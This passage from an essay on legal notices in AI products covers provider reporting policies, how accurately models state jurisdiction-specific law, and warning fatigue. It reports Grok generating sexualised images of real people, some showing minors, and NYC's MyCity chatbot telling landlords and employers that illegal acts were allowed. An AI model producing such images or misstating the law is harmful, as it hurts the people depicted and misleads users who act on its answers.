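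Brinsa criticizes Anthropic for not publishing its threshold for making a report, though he does not object to either report. If the woman really thought of Claude as a diary, she badly misunderstood her situation. Telling her plainly that staff may read flagged messages and report threats of violence could have corrected this. The information might have frightened her, but it would have been true and relevant to what she was doing.

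Nothing in OpenAI's criteria suggests that it would call the police about the tenant who wants to record her landlord, or about the cousin and his clip. Telling either of them "we may report you" would mislead them, even though OpenAI does report some people.

OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced measures for ChatGPT users who look for CSAM. A warning now interrupts them, explains the consequences and points to help, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026). OpenAI also removes the conversation and pauses access to ChatGPT for 24 hours, though specialist support remains available. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, account closure or a report to the authorities.

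This is a threat in Nozick's sense, but a fair one. OpenAI imposes the penalty immediately, so the user doesn't have to guess whether the company is serious. By contrast, the warning in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which apply to all kinds of misuse, is too vague to help anyone decide what to do. It states that users who break the rules may lose access or face "other penalties".

### X's warning to Grok users

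From late December 2025, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to undress real people in photographs, and it often did. According to the Jamaica Gleaner (2026), Grok's account posted thousands of sexualised images an hour, some of them showing minors. On 3 January, X announced that anyone who used Grok to make illegal material "will suffer the same consequences" as someone who uploads it. The Hitavada's *X To remove illegal content, permanently ban offending users* gives a fuller version of the statement, in which X said it removes such material, permanently suspends accounts and works with law enforcement "as necessary".

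The statement is partly a threat, because X decides whether to suspend an account, and partly a warning, because police and prosecutors decide whether to bring charges. X did not distinguish between these consequences, so readers could not easily tell which ones it was promising and which it was predicting.

X linked to its rules and to a page on its enforcement options, according to Roboin's *Misuse of Grok image editing on X is surging* (2026), but the statement itself did not explain what "illegal" meant. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Warns Grok Users After CSAM Images* reports that many users asked X's owner what the word meant, and that some wondered how he could bring legal action against people in other countries. These were reasonable questions on a worldwide service. Lawfare, a legal affairs site, noted that some of the fiercest criticism came from Indonesia, Malaysia and Britain. A picture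 may be a crime in one of these countries but not in another.

The main problem is the word "will", because X was promising consequences to anyone who made illegal content. The Jamaica Gleaner found it unclear what action, if any, the company had taken against users. If X was suspending only a small fraction of those who made such content, the statement greatly exaggerated the risk. Had it been suspending most of them, saying so would have made the threat more convincing.

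X also issued the warning while its tool was still making the pictures. *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* criticised the company for blaming users without announcing a fix. A user whose request succeeds within seconds has good reason to doubt that it was forbidden. By 15 January, X had told Ofcom, the British regulator, that it had taken measures to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images of people (Ofcom, 2026). These measures probably prevented more misuse than the warning did, since they also stopped people who were not afraid of being caught. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) was still open in October.

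### Is "may" honest enough?

A provider can make almost any threat literally true with the word "may". "We may report you to the police" is true if the company reports one user in a million, but most readers would assume a much higher risk. A better test than literal truth is whether a user who knew what the provider actually does would feel misled by the notice.

A provider can pass this test without publishing a detection rate that would reassure offenders. "Our system flagged this request" is true whenever a flag triggers the warning, and it implies a risk of detection. The provider can also name a penalty that it regularly imposes. It should mention the police only for the kinds of conduct it reports to them, and discuss lawsuits and prosecutions in a separate sentence about what other people might do.

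Exaggerated threats can also lose credibility. Suppose a user thinks it equally likely that the provider is bluffing about suspensions and that it suspends users half the time they make a certain kind of clip. If he makes three such clips and keeps his account, he should now think the chance that the threat is real is one in nine. He may then also doubt the provider's accurate statements about the law.

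### The case for firm wording

Some providers may be so anxious not to threaten anyone that they leave out the most useful information. If a company will close the cousin's account for posting the clip, a gentle sentence about "respecting other people's voices" misleads him about the consequences. He would surely prefer to hear about the penalty before he loses the account.

Decent evidence also supports firm wording. The deterrent message did best in the 2024 trial, and letters about audits and penalties work better than appeals to taxpayers' morals. On Ahmia, even the text that mentioned arrest led more people to sources of help than the neutral text did, so a stern message doesn't necessarily drive people away from support.

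A firm warning matters most for users like the uncle's former business partner, who already knows the law. "We flagged this request, and we will close your account if you publish the recording" gives him a new reason to stop, provided the company can detect the publication and intends to close his account. The same warning would be needlessly harsh for the niece, who only wants to play a clip at a party and might give up a lawful joke because of it.

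## Can a model state correctly the law that applies to a user?

A legal notice does no good if it describes the wrong law. Current models usually answer a simple legal question correctly when the user names the jurisdiction. They are much less reliable when they have to guess where the user is, recall an exact figure for one state, or name the provision that supports their answer. A provider can avoid many of these errors by having its model claim less.

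### Five steps

To tell a user whether an act is lawful, a system has to find out where the user is and where the act takes place, decide which jurisdiction's law governs, state the current law, look for exceptions, and apply the result to the user's facts. The user may not have mentioned some of those facts.

A static notice requires almost none of this work because it makes no claim about the user's case. A model that includes a legal note in its answer attempts all five steps, often in a single sentence, so the user can't see which steps it got wrong or skipped.

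A model can misstate current law because it learns most of its law from text written before its training ended. For example, Denmark's ban on voice imitations was delayed, so a model trained on January's forecasts about it could have described the ban as law before it was.

### Recording the landlord

Suppose the tenant who wants to record her landlord lives in Tennessee and he has moved to California. She asks an assistant how to record a call without his noticing but mentions neither state.

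Under US federal law, someone who takes part in a call may record it without telling anyone, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or a civil wrong (18 U.S.C. § 2511(2)(d)). Section 39-13-601 of the Tennessee Code contains much the same rule, which lawyers call one-party consent. If the landlord still lived in Tennessee, she could record him.

In California, section 632 of the Penal Code makes it a crime to record a "confidential communication" unless all parties consent, with a fine of up to $2,500 per violation, imprisonment or both. A call is confidential if the circumstances suggest that either person wants to keep it between them. If either phone is mobile or cordless, section 632.7 requires everyone's consent even when the call isn't confidential. Under section 637.2, the landlord could sue for $5,000 per violation or three times his actual loss, whichever is greater.

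In *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006), the California Supreme Court had to decide which state's rule governed a similar call. A brokerage's Georgia office had secretly recorded calls with clients in California. Georgia allows recording with one party's consent. The court applied California's law, reasoning that Californians would otherwise lose much of their protection, while Georgia would lose little if firms had to tell callers about the recording. But it refused to award damages for past calls, because the firm might reasonably have relied on Georgia's rule.

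The landlord would therefore have a decent argument in a California court. It isn't certain to succeed, because *Kearney* involved a business that recorded calls routinely, and a court in Tennessee might treat a single tenant differently. A careful lawyer would hesitate to give the tenant a plain "legal" or "illegal".

Exceptions also make the law harder to state correctly. Section 633.5 of California's Penal Code lets one party record a call to gather evidence that another party is committing certain crimes, including extortion and violent felonies. The landlord's broken promise about repairs doesn't qualify, but a threat to have the tenant beaten up might.

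Suppose instead that he has moved to Germany. Under section 201 of the German Criminal Code, recording another person's private words without authority carries up to three years in prison or a fine. German criminal law covers acts committed in Germany, and section 9 treats an offence as committed both where the offender acts and where any result that is part of the offence occurs. The tenant's phone makes the recording in Tennessee, so it is arguable whether any part of the offence happens in Germany. If she records the same call while on holiday in Berlin, there is much less doubt that German law covers it.

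| Tenant is in | Landlord is in | May she record him secretly? |
|---|---|---|
| Tennessee | Tennessee | Yes, unless she means to commit a crime or civil wrong |
| Tennessee | California | Federal and Tennessee law allow it, but he may be able to sue her in California |
| Tennessee | Germany | Federal and Tennessee law allow it; whether German law reaches her is arguable |
| Germany | Tennessee | No, unless she has a legal justification |

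The tenant types the same question in all four cases. Even she may not know where the landlord will be when he answers the phone, because people keep their mobile numbers when they move.

### How errors multiply

Each step depends on the ones before it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system locates both people correctly in 90 per cent of conversations, picks the right governing law in 90 per cent of those, and then states that law correctly in 85 per cent of those. It gets all three steps right in about 69 per cent of conversations (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.85). If it must also get the exceptions and the user's facts right, and manages each nine times in ten, the figure drops to about 56 per cent.

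The chance of a right answer is somewhat higher than this, because some mistakes don't change the answer. If the model assumes that the tenant and her landlord are both in Kentucky when they are both in Tennessee, it will still correctly tell her that she may record him, because both states require only one party's consent. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), which tested 18 AI agents on multi-step legal tasks, found that agents sometimes reached right answers for wrong reasons.

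A model can seem to know the law better than it does if its answers are right by luck. Most US states allow a conversation to be recorded with one party's consent, so a model that gave every user that rule would score well on a test averaged over the states. But it would mislead users in California, which generally requires the consent of all parties.

### What a system knows about location

A provider can usually see the user's network (IP) address, which gives a rough location. That location will be wrong if the user connects through a virtual private network or an employer's system in another state. Even when it is right, it shows only where one device is at one moment, not where the landlord is.

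Account details go out of date. A user may have moved since giving a billing address, and a student abroad may still pay with a card from home. A provider may also keep such details from the model to protect privacy, so that the model has only the conversation to rely on.

A Chinese student in Ohio who writes in Chinese still needs to know Ohio's law, so a model that infers the user's country from their language can state the wrong law. Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, tested whether models make this inference. They gave seven models 60 short prompts about public rules, such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage", in both English and Chinese, without naming a country.

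When the researchers told the models to give a single answer, 74.5 per cent of the English replies assumed US rules, and 53.3 per cent of the Chinese replies assumed China's. Without that instruction, models from American developers assumed US rules in 29 per cent of their English replies, and models from Chinese developers did so in 16 per cent. Most of the other replies compared several countries or stayed general.

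So models default to American law in English, but mainly when something pushes them to choose one country's law. A short legal note may well have the same effect, because one sentence has no room to compare the laws of several countries. But the test probably exaggerates the problem for ordinary conversations, because its prompts were bare phrases and real users often reveal where they live.

The user's own words are usually the best evidence, but they need careful reading too. *WildSEEK* (2026), a set of tests for models that answer people's questions, marks a reply down if it assumes US law without a clear American cue in the query, such as a mention of the W-2 tax form or Medicare. Australia's public health insurance is also called Medicare, so someone applying this rule, which is meant to catch American bias, could still mistake an Australian for an American.

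### Tests across states and countries

Even if a model knows which state the user is in, it can give another state's law or an outdated version of the correct law.

In *Right Number, Wrong State?*, Feng (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for three income limits in Medicaid and a related programme, which provide public health insurance to Americans on low incomes. The questions covered all 50 states and the District of Columbia, and the models could not search the internet. They gave the correct limits for pregnant women and infants in 48 to 68 per cent of replies, and the correct limit for parents in only 21 to 28 per cent.

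Many wrong answers were limits that currently apply in another state. GPT-5.6 Sol gave another state's current figure in both of its attempts at 25 of the 153 items, and Claude did so for 10. GPT, for example, gave a Maryland limit as the one for pregnant women in Louisiana. Such errors are hard to spot because a search for the number will turn up an official page.

Other answers gave an outdated figure for the right state. Claude's figure for parents in Oklahoma was that state's limit in 2018, though it could be mistaken for a mix-up between states because it matches Iowa's current limit. Feng found that counting every match with another state as a mix-up would have inflated the total from 10 to 37 for Claude and from 25 to 47 for GPT. The type of error matters to a provider because better location data would not have corrected the Oklahoma answer, which required a newer source.

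This test was harsh because it required exact percentages, some of which change every year, from models running with little or no reasoning. Rules about recording calls rarely change, and many websites explain them. A model should therefore be more likely to state correctly that California requires everyone's consent than to give the correct current fine. Notices that include a penalty or a deadline are closer to what Feng tested.

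Models seem to give worse answers about the law of smaller jurisdictions. In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) took 100 legal problems from an online advice forum, removed clues to location, and asked three leading models of late 2024 about each problem in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. The models had to name a law and summarise it, and lawyers checked the summaries against the text of the law. The lawyers found errors in 45 per cent of the answers for Los Angeles, 55 per cent for London and 61 per cent for Sydney.

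These figures include minor errors. For example, one answer gave the correct deadline of 21 days for a Californian landlord to return a deposit, but cited the wrong subsection. Serious errors occurred in 24 per cent of answers for Los Angeles, 37 per cent for London and 46 per cent for Sydney.

Curran and colleagues suspect that models are less accurate about places that people write less about. Their Australian results fit this explanation. Errors appeared in 39 per cent of the answers that cited the national Fair Work Act and in all 32 that cited the tenancy law of New South Wales, the state that includes Sydney. An assistant could answer a Californian tenant's questions well and still be nearly useless to an Australian tenant, and a provider would miss this if it tested the assistant only in California.

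*CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on identical facts under the laws of China, California and Germany. For example, if a 16-year-old buys a paid online membership, the contract may need a guardian's approval in China, while in California the teenager may be able to cancel it. In one task, the models answered a multiple-choice question about a single named jurisdiction. In another, they had to match each of the three jurisdictions to its legal result. The table gives percentages, and the citation score combines the share of the model's cited provisions that were correct with the share of the correct provisions that it cited.

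| Model | One named jurisdiction | All three matched correctly | Citation score, one jurisdiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3 | 86.9 | 60.6 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 97.8 | 71.8 | 60.6 |
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6 | 43.7 | 60.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 40.5 | 46.1 |

The first column overstates how well models do. Yang and colleagues kept a question only if three AI models had already agreed on the answer and the sources, which removed many questions that models find hard. Still, the near-perfect scores suggest that knowing the jurisdiction helps a model a lot on common questions.

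The second column may understate how well a model knows the law. GPT-5.6 was right about each jurisdiction roughly half the time. It was right about all three in 44 per cent of cases, compared with the 11 per cent or so expected if its mistakes had been independent. It tended to get the whole item right or the whole item wrong, so its mistakes look more like trouble with the task's format than ignorance of German law, though Claude's score shows that the task is feasible.

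The citation scores are the most worrying for legal notices. All four models chose the right answer almost every time but often failed to name the law behind it.

### Hallucination rates

A legal hallucination is a false statement of law, or an invented legal source, that a model presents as real. Published hallucination rates vary so widely that a single figure means little unless the reader knows what the models were asked.

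The best-known early figure comes from *Large Legal Fictions* (Dahl, Magesh and colleagues, 2024), a Stanford study in which public models hallucinated at least 58 per cent of the time when asked direct questions about American federal court cases. The models also often accepted a user's mistaken assumptions about the law. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), also from Stanford, examined commercial research tools that look up legal documents before answering. The version published in 2025 reports that those tools hallucinated on 17 to 33 per cent of queries. Both studies are out of date because providers have replaced the models they tested.

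Newer models still answer far more legal questions correctly when they can look things up. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models released between February and June 2026 on 413 research questions written by practising US attorneys. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered 42.9 per cent fully correctly when it could search the web and a database of court decisions, and 8.7 per cent without these tools. On average, the models did worse when a question required reconciling conflicting authorities, as the tenant's call to California does.

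A short legal notice has fewer ways to be wrong than the lawyers' work that Drozdov and colleagues tested, so a provider shouldn't conclude that more than half of its notices will be wrong. Their model answers averaged 536 words, and a response had to satisfy all of about nine criteria and cite valid sources. A model that met each of nine criteria 91 per cent of the time, independently, would meet all nine only about 43 per cent of the time. The sentence "California requires everyone on the call to agree" makes only one claim. But a lawyer can check a flawed memo, while the tenant may simply act on what she reads.

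Questions from voters are a closer comparison because they come from ordinary people who want a short answer about the rules where they live. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), a study of chatbots before the US elections in November, found 29 per cent of replies to general English questions incomplete, inaccurate or outdated. Most of these only left something out. ISD judged that 12 per cent could seriously mislead a voter. GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for Muse Spark, which twice gave the wrong date for the election.

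Voting rules may be easier to state correctly than most law, because election officials publish them prominently. Retrieval did less well with state unemployment insurance. Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) report that, in earlier work, standard retrieval systems correctly answered only 70 per cent of yes-or-no questions about it, when guessing would get about half right if the answers were evenly split.

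Invented citations attract the most publicity. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) cites a database kept by Damien Charlotin that listed 2,199 court cases involving AI hallucinations by 16 October 2026. The count can't be converted into an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI or how many inventions the courts overlooked. It also has limited relevance to short notices, which rarely need to cite a case. In the three-city test by Curran and colleagues, only 0.5 per cent of answers named a law that did not exist. The models usually named a real law but misdescribed it or pointed to the wrong part.

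### Two directions of error

A model can call a lawful act unlawful, or an unlawful act lawful. An average error rate hides the difference.

For *Can an LLM tell me if I can legally get an abortion?*, Encarnación and Metaxa asked ChatGPT and Gemini about abortion law in Alabama, Pennsylvania and New Jersey. ChatGPT wrongly said that New Jersey requires a 24-hour wait between the first consultation and an abortion. Across both models, 34 per cent of the 108 longer answers contained false or misleading information, and answers about New Jersey, the least restrictive of the three states, had the most.

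This pilot covered only older models and three states, so it is not enough to conclude that models generally exaggerate restrictions. Escher and colleagues cite a larger 2026 audit by Encarnación, Christen Hammock Jones and Metaxa as evidence that chatbots are unreliable about who is eligible for an abortion under different state laws.

The pilot also shows how a model that knows the law can still give a wrong answer because a fact is missing. In some questions, Encarnación and Metaxa asked whether a person has to wait for a D&C, a procedure that doctors use for abortions and for other purposes. In a state with a waiting period for abortions, the answer depends on the reason for the procedure. They told the models to answer only yes or no, and counted either answer as wrong where the reason mattered.

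New York City's MyCity chatbot made the opposite kind of error. The city launched it in October 2023 to answer business owners' questions. In March 2024 the news site The Markup reported that the chatbot had said landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers, employers could take a share of their workers' tips, and shops could refuse cash. New York bans all three, with some exceptions. Ten of The Markup's staff asked the chatbot about the vouchers, and all ten got the wrong answer.

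MyCity's answers were worse than not mentioning the voucher law, which would have left a landlord no more ignorant than before. Telling him that he may refuse vouchers gives him a reason to stop checking, and in this case he could have cited the city government as his authority.

Models tend to accept a user's assumptions, which could lead them to make either error. The landlord who wants to keep his tenant's whole deposit will probably ask for a letter saying he is entitled to it, and a compliant model may write one even if he isn't. A nervous user who asks "How much trouble am I in for recording that call?" might get a list of penalties for something lawful.

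It is easier for providers to trade one of these errors for the other than to eliminate both. A model trained never to repeat MyCity's mistakes could call everything legally doubtful, which would produce many more false alarms. False alarms can also harm users, for example by discouraging someone from seeking lawful medical care.

### Remedies

When a model doesn't know which location's law applies, the obvious remedy is to ask the user. The tenant can answer "Which state are you in, and where will your landlord be?" in a few seconds. Wang and Suresh recommend that models either ask for the location or state which place their answer covers.

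Models have often failed to ask useful follow-up questions. *Getting in the Door* (2024) tested AI for deciding whom a legal aid organisation can help, and an expert found that the system missed such questions in 63 per cent of cases. Attorneys who reviewed conversations for Escher and colleagues made a similar complaint about newer chatbots. But some users won't want to reveal where they are, and several questions before every answer would be tiresome, so a model should ask only if the user's reply could change its answer.

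Knowing a user's location may also make a model more likely to give legal advice. Escher and colleagues found that 21 of 23 models gave advice more often when the user mentioned a jurisdiction, though the typical increase was only about four percentage points.

If the model doesn't ask where the user is, it can state its assumption. Escher and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 Pro whether shouting "I resign" at a manager counts as resigning, without saying where this had happened. The reply began, "Assuming you're in California". From those four words, a reader in Texas knows that the answer may not apply. For the tenant's call, the model would have to state an assumption about each person's location.

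Citing an official source helps users who are willing to read it, but the source may not support the answer. Magesh and colleagues describe a research tool's answer that people can sue the US government over certain misconduct by federal officers only if it happened during a search, seizure or arrest. The document cited in the answer stated the opposite. Checking only that the source exists would not have caught this error.

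Sometimes a model cites a real source that supports its statement, but another rule applies to the user. Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, use the American rule on appeal deadlines as an example. Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure normally gives the loser of a civil case 30 days to appeal. The next paragraph of the rule gives 60 days if the federal government is a party. A model that cites the first paragraph to someone suing a federal agency has cited a real law and still given the wrong deadline. Providers should check whether a source covers this user, in this place and on this date, which is much harder than checking a link.

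A model could also flag its uncertain answers if it could identify them, but Dahl and colleagues found that the early models were bad at predicting their own hallucinations. Repeating the question gives a better signal. Curran and colleagues put each question to each model ten times and found that the more often a model gave the same answer, the less likely that answer was to be wrong. A provider could run a similar check in the background and leave out the legal note when the answers differ.

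But a model can be consistently wrong. In Feng's test, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same answer twice for 93 per cent of its 153 items, and for 62 items that repeated answer was wrong. Two attempts with randomness turned off are a much weaker check than ten varied ones, but the result suggests that repeating a question exposes guesses better than firmly learned mistakes.

Fixed text that lawyers have checked deals with the third step. The model would recognise that a question is about recording calls, and the system would insert an approved sentence for the relevant state. This is practical for a few dozen common topics, provided somebody updates the text when the law changes. It does not correct a wrong location. In the invented example above, raising the accuracy of the stated law from 85 to 99 per cent increases the chance of getting the first three steps right from 69 to only 80 per cent.

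Finally, a model can say that laws differ. That statement alone is nearly as uninformative as SB 11's warning, but it becomes useful when the model adds what the difference depends on and what the user can safely do.

For the tenant, the model could write: "Some places, including California, require everyone on a call to agree to a recording. Ask your landlord first, or get his promise by email." This note is correct in all four rows of the table, so the model can write it without knowing where anybody is. She won't learn from it whether she could legally record him in secret. If the landlord would refuse both requests, she needs that answer, and the model should ask where they both are before it tries to give one.

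## What do unneeded warnings cost?

An unneeded legal notice takes a few seconds of a lawful user's time and, at worst, leads her to give up something she was entitled to do. Over time, irrelevant warnings may do more harm, because people who see many of them stop paying attention to the few that matter. In one three-week experiment, the share of risky apps that people rejected fell from 87 to 55 per cent when the warning always looked the same. Since most requests to an AI system are lawful, even a good detector can produce far more false alarms than correct warnings. Whether that is acceptable depends mainly on how much harm the correct warnings prevent.

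### From seeing a warning to acting on it

A warning changes what people do only if they notice, understand and believe it, and are then willing to act on it. In *You've Been Warned*, Egelman, Cranor and Hong (2008) used a more detailed version of this sequence to find out why people ignore browser warnings about phishing sites, which imitate trusted websites to steal personal details.

Researchers invited 60 people to what they described as a study of online shopping. After each purchase, the researchers sent an email that seemed to come from Amazon or eBay and linked to a fake login page. The warning each person saw depended on the browser they already used.

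| Warning | People | Entered details on a fake site |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox, interrupts the user | 20 | 0 |
| Internet Explorer, interrupts the user | 20 | 9 |
| Internet Explorer, small pop-up | 10 | 9 |
| None | 10 | 9 |

The pop-up did no better than having no warning. It took up to five seconds to appear, and anyone who was typing by then dismissed it by accident. Two of the ten people never knew there had been a warning.

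Many people who noticed a warning misunderstood it. Only 27 of 47 knew that it had something to do with fraudulent websites. One thought it meant that security was tight because the items were cheap and came from abroad.

All but three of the people who ignored a warning said they did not trust it. One person trusted the warning but thought that, since the browser still offered a way to continue, it "couldn't be that bad". An AI system that adds a legal note and then does what the user asked could give the same impression.

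Half of the people who saw Internet Explorer's interrupting warning said they had seen it before, compared with a fifth of those who saw Firefox's. Internet Explorer used a similar screen for less serious problems. People who recognised a warning were less likely to read it fully and more likely to ignore it. The groups were small, and the researchers did not assign browsers at random, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the browsers' users.

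A warning to the tenant who wants to record her landlord could fail at any of these stages. She might skip the last line of a long answer, or not know what "all-party consent" means. She might doubt that a chatbot is right about the law. Or she might believe the warning and still decide that getting the repairs done is worth the risk.

### Obeying without understanding

Google's Chrome browser warns people when their connection to a website may not be private. In *Improving SSL Warnings*, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues rewrote this warning in short, plain language so that people would understand it. They then asked people whether the risk of ignoring it while checking email was that a hacker might read their messages or that their computer might get a virus. The share who correctly chose the hacker was 38 per cent with the old text and 49 per cent with the new, which is about what guessing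 would achieve.

The researchers also tried the warnings on people who were using the browser. People turned back at 30.9 per cent of the old warnings, and new text in the old layout raised this only to 32.1 per cent. A new layout, which had a bright button for going back and hid the link for continuing behind the word "Advanced", raised it to 58.3 per cent.

Google's design made many more people obey the warning without understanding it much better. That is reasonable for a browser, where turning back is usually the safer choice. A legal notice with the same design could stop the niece from making her birthday clip as easily as it stopped her cousin from posting his. A provider that counts only how many people turn back would record both as successes.

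People heed many warnings. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) recorded more than 25 million warnings in Chrome and Firefox. Warnings about phishing and malicious software were almost always correct, and people continued past only 7 to 23 per cent of them. Warnings about insecure connections are often false alarms, because badly configured websites also trigger them. People continued past 33 per cent of these in Firefox and 70 per cent in Chrome.

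Firefox users heeded the warnings far more often than Chrome users did. Even if false alarms had taught people to ignore warnings, that wouldn't explain the difference. Part of it may arise because Firefox could remember that a user had accepted a particular site, while Chrome repeated the warning on every visit. Akhawe and Felt imagine someone who leaves one faulty site and visits another nine times. With the same behavior, she ignores one of two warnings in Firefox and nine of ten in Chrome. The repetition may also have made Chrome users pay less attention. A voice-cloning company could copy Firefox and stop repeating a notice about a recording once the user has responded to it.

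*Your Reputation Precedes You* (Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues) found that people's browsing history and a site's reputation affected whether they heeded Chrome's malware warnings. Someone who has cloned friends' voices for a year without trouble may similarly doubt a warning that this is risky.

### How repetition dulls a warning

Habituation is paying less attention to a warning after seeing it repeatedly. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues measured this in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* by scanning the brains and tracking the eyes of 15 people as they looked at computer warnings on five consecutive days. On average, their eyes paused on an image 9.1 times on the first day and 7.4 times on the fifth. Their attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to make up for the decline.

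The researchers also ran a field experiment to see whether people would ignore real warnings, as well as look away from pictures in a scanner. They built an app store and asked 102 students to install and rank three apps every weekday for three weeks. Before each installation, the store listed what the app would be allowed to do. The researchers told the students to reject any app that could charge their credit card, delete their photos, record them at any time or sell their browsing data. The students had to pass a quiz on these four rules before starting.

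At first, the students rejected 87 per cent of the risky apps. After three weeks, those who always saw the same warning design rejected 55 per cent, while those whose warning kept changing its look, sometimes with an animation, rejected 76 per cent.

Ignorance can't easily explain the decline, since everyone had passed the quiz. Some students may have wanted to finish the day's task, but that was equally true of both groups, so the 21-point gap between them is good evidence that habituation played a part. The students saw fewer than five warnings a day on average. Nearly two-thirds of those warnings listed only harmless permissions, so the students usually had no reason to stop.

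The effect can also spread from one kind of message to another. *The Fog of Warnings* reports three experiments in which people who had grown used to ordinary software notifications paid less attention to security warnings. The problem was smaller when the warnings looked different from the notifications or required a different response. Some users who are used to seeing "check important facts" in grey type may therefore pay less attention to a legal notice in the same type, even the first time it appears.

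Varying the wording of a model's notes may not prevent habituation. Vance and colleagues varied colours, symbols and movement, not phrasing. If a model ends every third answer with some version of "laws vary, so check your local rules", a hurried reader would notice little difference between them.

### Warnings on everything in California

California's Proposition 65, passed in 1986, requires businesses to warn people before exposing them to chemicals that the state lists as causing cancer or reproductive harm. In 2016 the state's Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment approved a short version of the warning for products with little room on the label. It could consist of the words "Cancer and Reproductive Harm" and a web address, without naming any chemical.

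OEHHA's *Proposition 65 Initial Statement of Reasons* (2023) describes businesses putting the short warning on washing machines, refrigerators and stoves, which had plenty of room for the full one. Some warned about chemicals sealed inside a motor, where no customer would touch them. An office manager at a company that made pet beds told a customer that nothing in the bed could cause cancer, but wrongly claimed that the company had to put the warning on everything.

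Between January 2019 and March 2023, OEHHA wrote to 40 businesses, 33 of which used the short warning, to ask which chemicals their warnings were for. Most did not identify any exposure likely to need a warning. OEHHA chose which businesses to ask, so their answers don't show what share of all Proposition 65 warnings are unnecessary, but unnecessary warnings were common.

Businesses had a good reason to give unnecessary warnings. Private parties can enforce Proposition 65, and *Changes to California Proposition 65 Short Form Warnings*, a summary by the law firm Spencer Fane, reports that they reach thousands of settlements a year, often for $25,000 to $50,000 each. An unnecessary warning costs a business very little to print. SB 11 would have given AI providers a similar incentive, because it penalised missing warnings but not needless ones.

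A shop worker told OEHHA that some customers were "numb to the warning labels", while others wanted to know what the harmful substance was and were frustrated that the staff couldn't tell them. The short warning was so common that some customers stopped noticing it, and it gave too little information to help those who wanted to know more.

OEHHA's remedy was to make the warning more specific. Its new rules, explained in the *Proposition 65 Final Statement of Reasons* (2024), require the short version to name at least one chemical, which lengthens it from 2–5 words to 8–14. The requirement applies to products made or labelled from January 2028. OEHHA expects that businesses will first check whether there is a chemical to name, and that some will then drop the warning.

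The same discipline could help an AI provider. A model that may mention the law only when it can name the act and the place where it is unlawful can't add "this may be illegal" to everything, but it is more likely to state the law wrongly. California has had a comparable problem with its chemical warnings. In May 2025 a federal court permanently barred the state from requiring them for acrylamide in food, according to Mondaq's *Federal Judge Finds Proposition 65 Warning Unconstitutional*. The California Chamber of Commerce had challenged the warnings, arguing that there was no solid scientific consensus about the danger.

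Proposition 65 has also done some good that doesn't depend on anyone reading the labels. Silent Spring Institute's *Companies quietly switching out toxic product ingredients in response to California law* (2025) reports on a study that found such laws can shift markets towards safer products. In interviews quoted in OEHHA's *Informing Californians' Choices and Reducing Chemical Exposures*, manufacturers said they often remove listed chemicals or ask suppliers for alternatives.

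A compulsory legal notice could improve AI tools in the same way only if a provider could avoid displaying it by making its tool safer. Australia's standard allows this, because a provider with better controls leaves the "high impact" category. But under SB 11, a voice-cloning company that checked every speaker's consent would still have had to display the link.

### Chatbot disclaimers and refusals

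People do notice some chatbot disclosures, at least in experiments. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment in which some people, before a conversation, saw a label saying that they would be talking to an AI system. Others saw a disclosure that the chatbot intended to persuade them. Afterwards, 98 per cent of the first group remembered the label and 79 per cent of the second remembered the disclosure.

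Recall overstates how many people noticed the label, though. In the control group, which saw no label, 29 per cent said they had seen one. A provider that surveys its users about a legal notice should also ask people who never received it whether they saw it.

People also learned very little from the label, because 98 per cent of the control group already knew they were talking to a chatbot. The disclosure about persuasion was less memorable, but it made people harder to persuade. This is encouraging for legal notices that tell users something new. But these people saw one notice before one conversation, whereas someone who uses an assistant every day may see hundreds.

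*The Transparency Trap* (2026) points out that AI systems often repeat similar disclaimers regardless of the topic, the risk or the system's confidence, so users may come to ignore them. Users may also discount a disclaimer when the rest of the answer looks authoritative. Both problems are worse when a legal note follows ten confident instructions for recording a phone call.

When a model refuses, users seem to care more about how much help they get than about hearing a reason. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) collected 3,840 ratings of chatbot replies from 480 people, who imagined making each request with an innocent or a malicious motive. The replies ranged from "I can't answer that" to full help, and included refusals that gave a reason. Among the replies that withheld something, people preferred "partial compliance", a vague and general answer with no explicit refusal,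 which reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal.

This is a problem for anyone who wants models to mention the law. The kind of refusal participants liked most gives no sign that there was anything to refuse, so the cousin would get a vague answer and not learn that he needs his uncle's permission. Participants also liked full help best, whether they imagined having an innocent or a malicious motive. User satisfaction is therefore a poor guide to whether a notice was worth giving. The study did not test legal reasons separately, and people who only imagine a plan may react differently from people who have one.

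### Why most warnings can be wrong

Suppose an AI system receives a million requests and 1 in 1,000 is unlawful. Its detector catches 90 per cent of the unlawful requests and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the lawful ones. The system then gives 900 correct warnings (90 per cent of 1,000) and 19,980 false alarms (2 per cent of 999,000), so only about 4 per cent of its warnings are correct.

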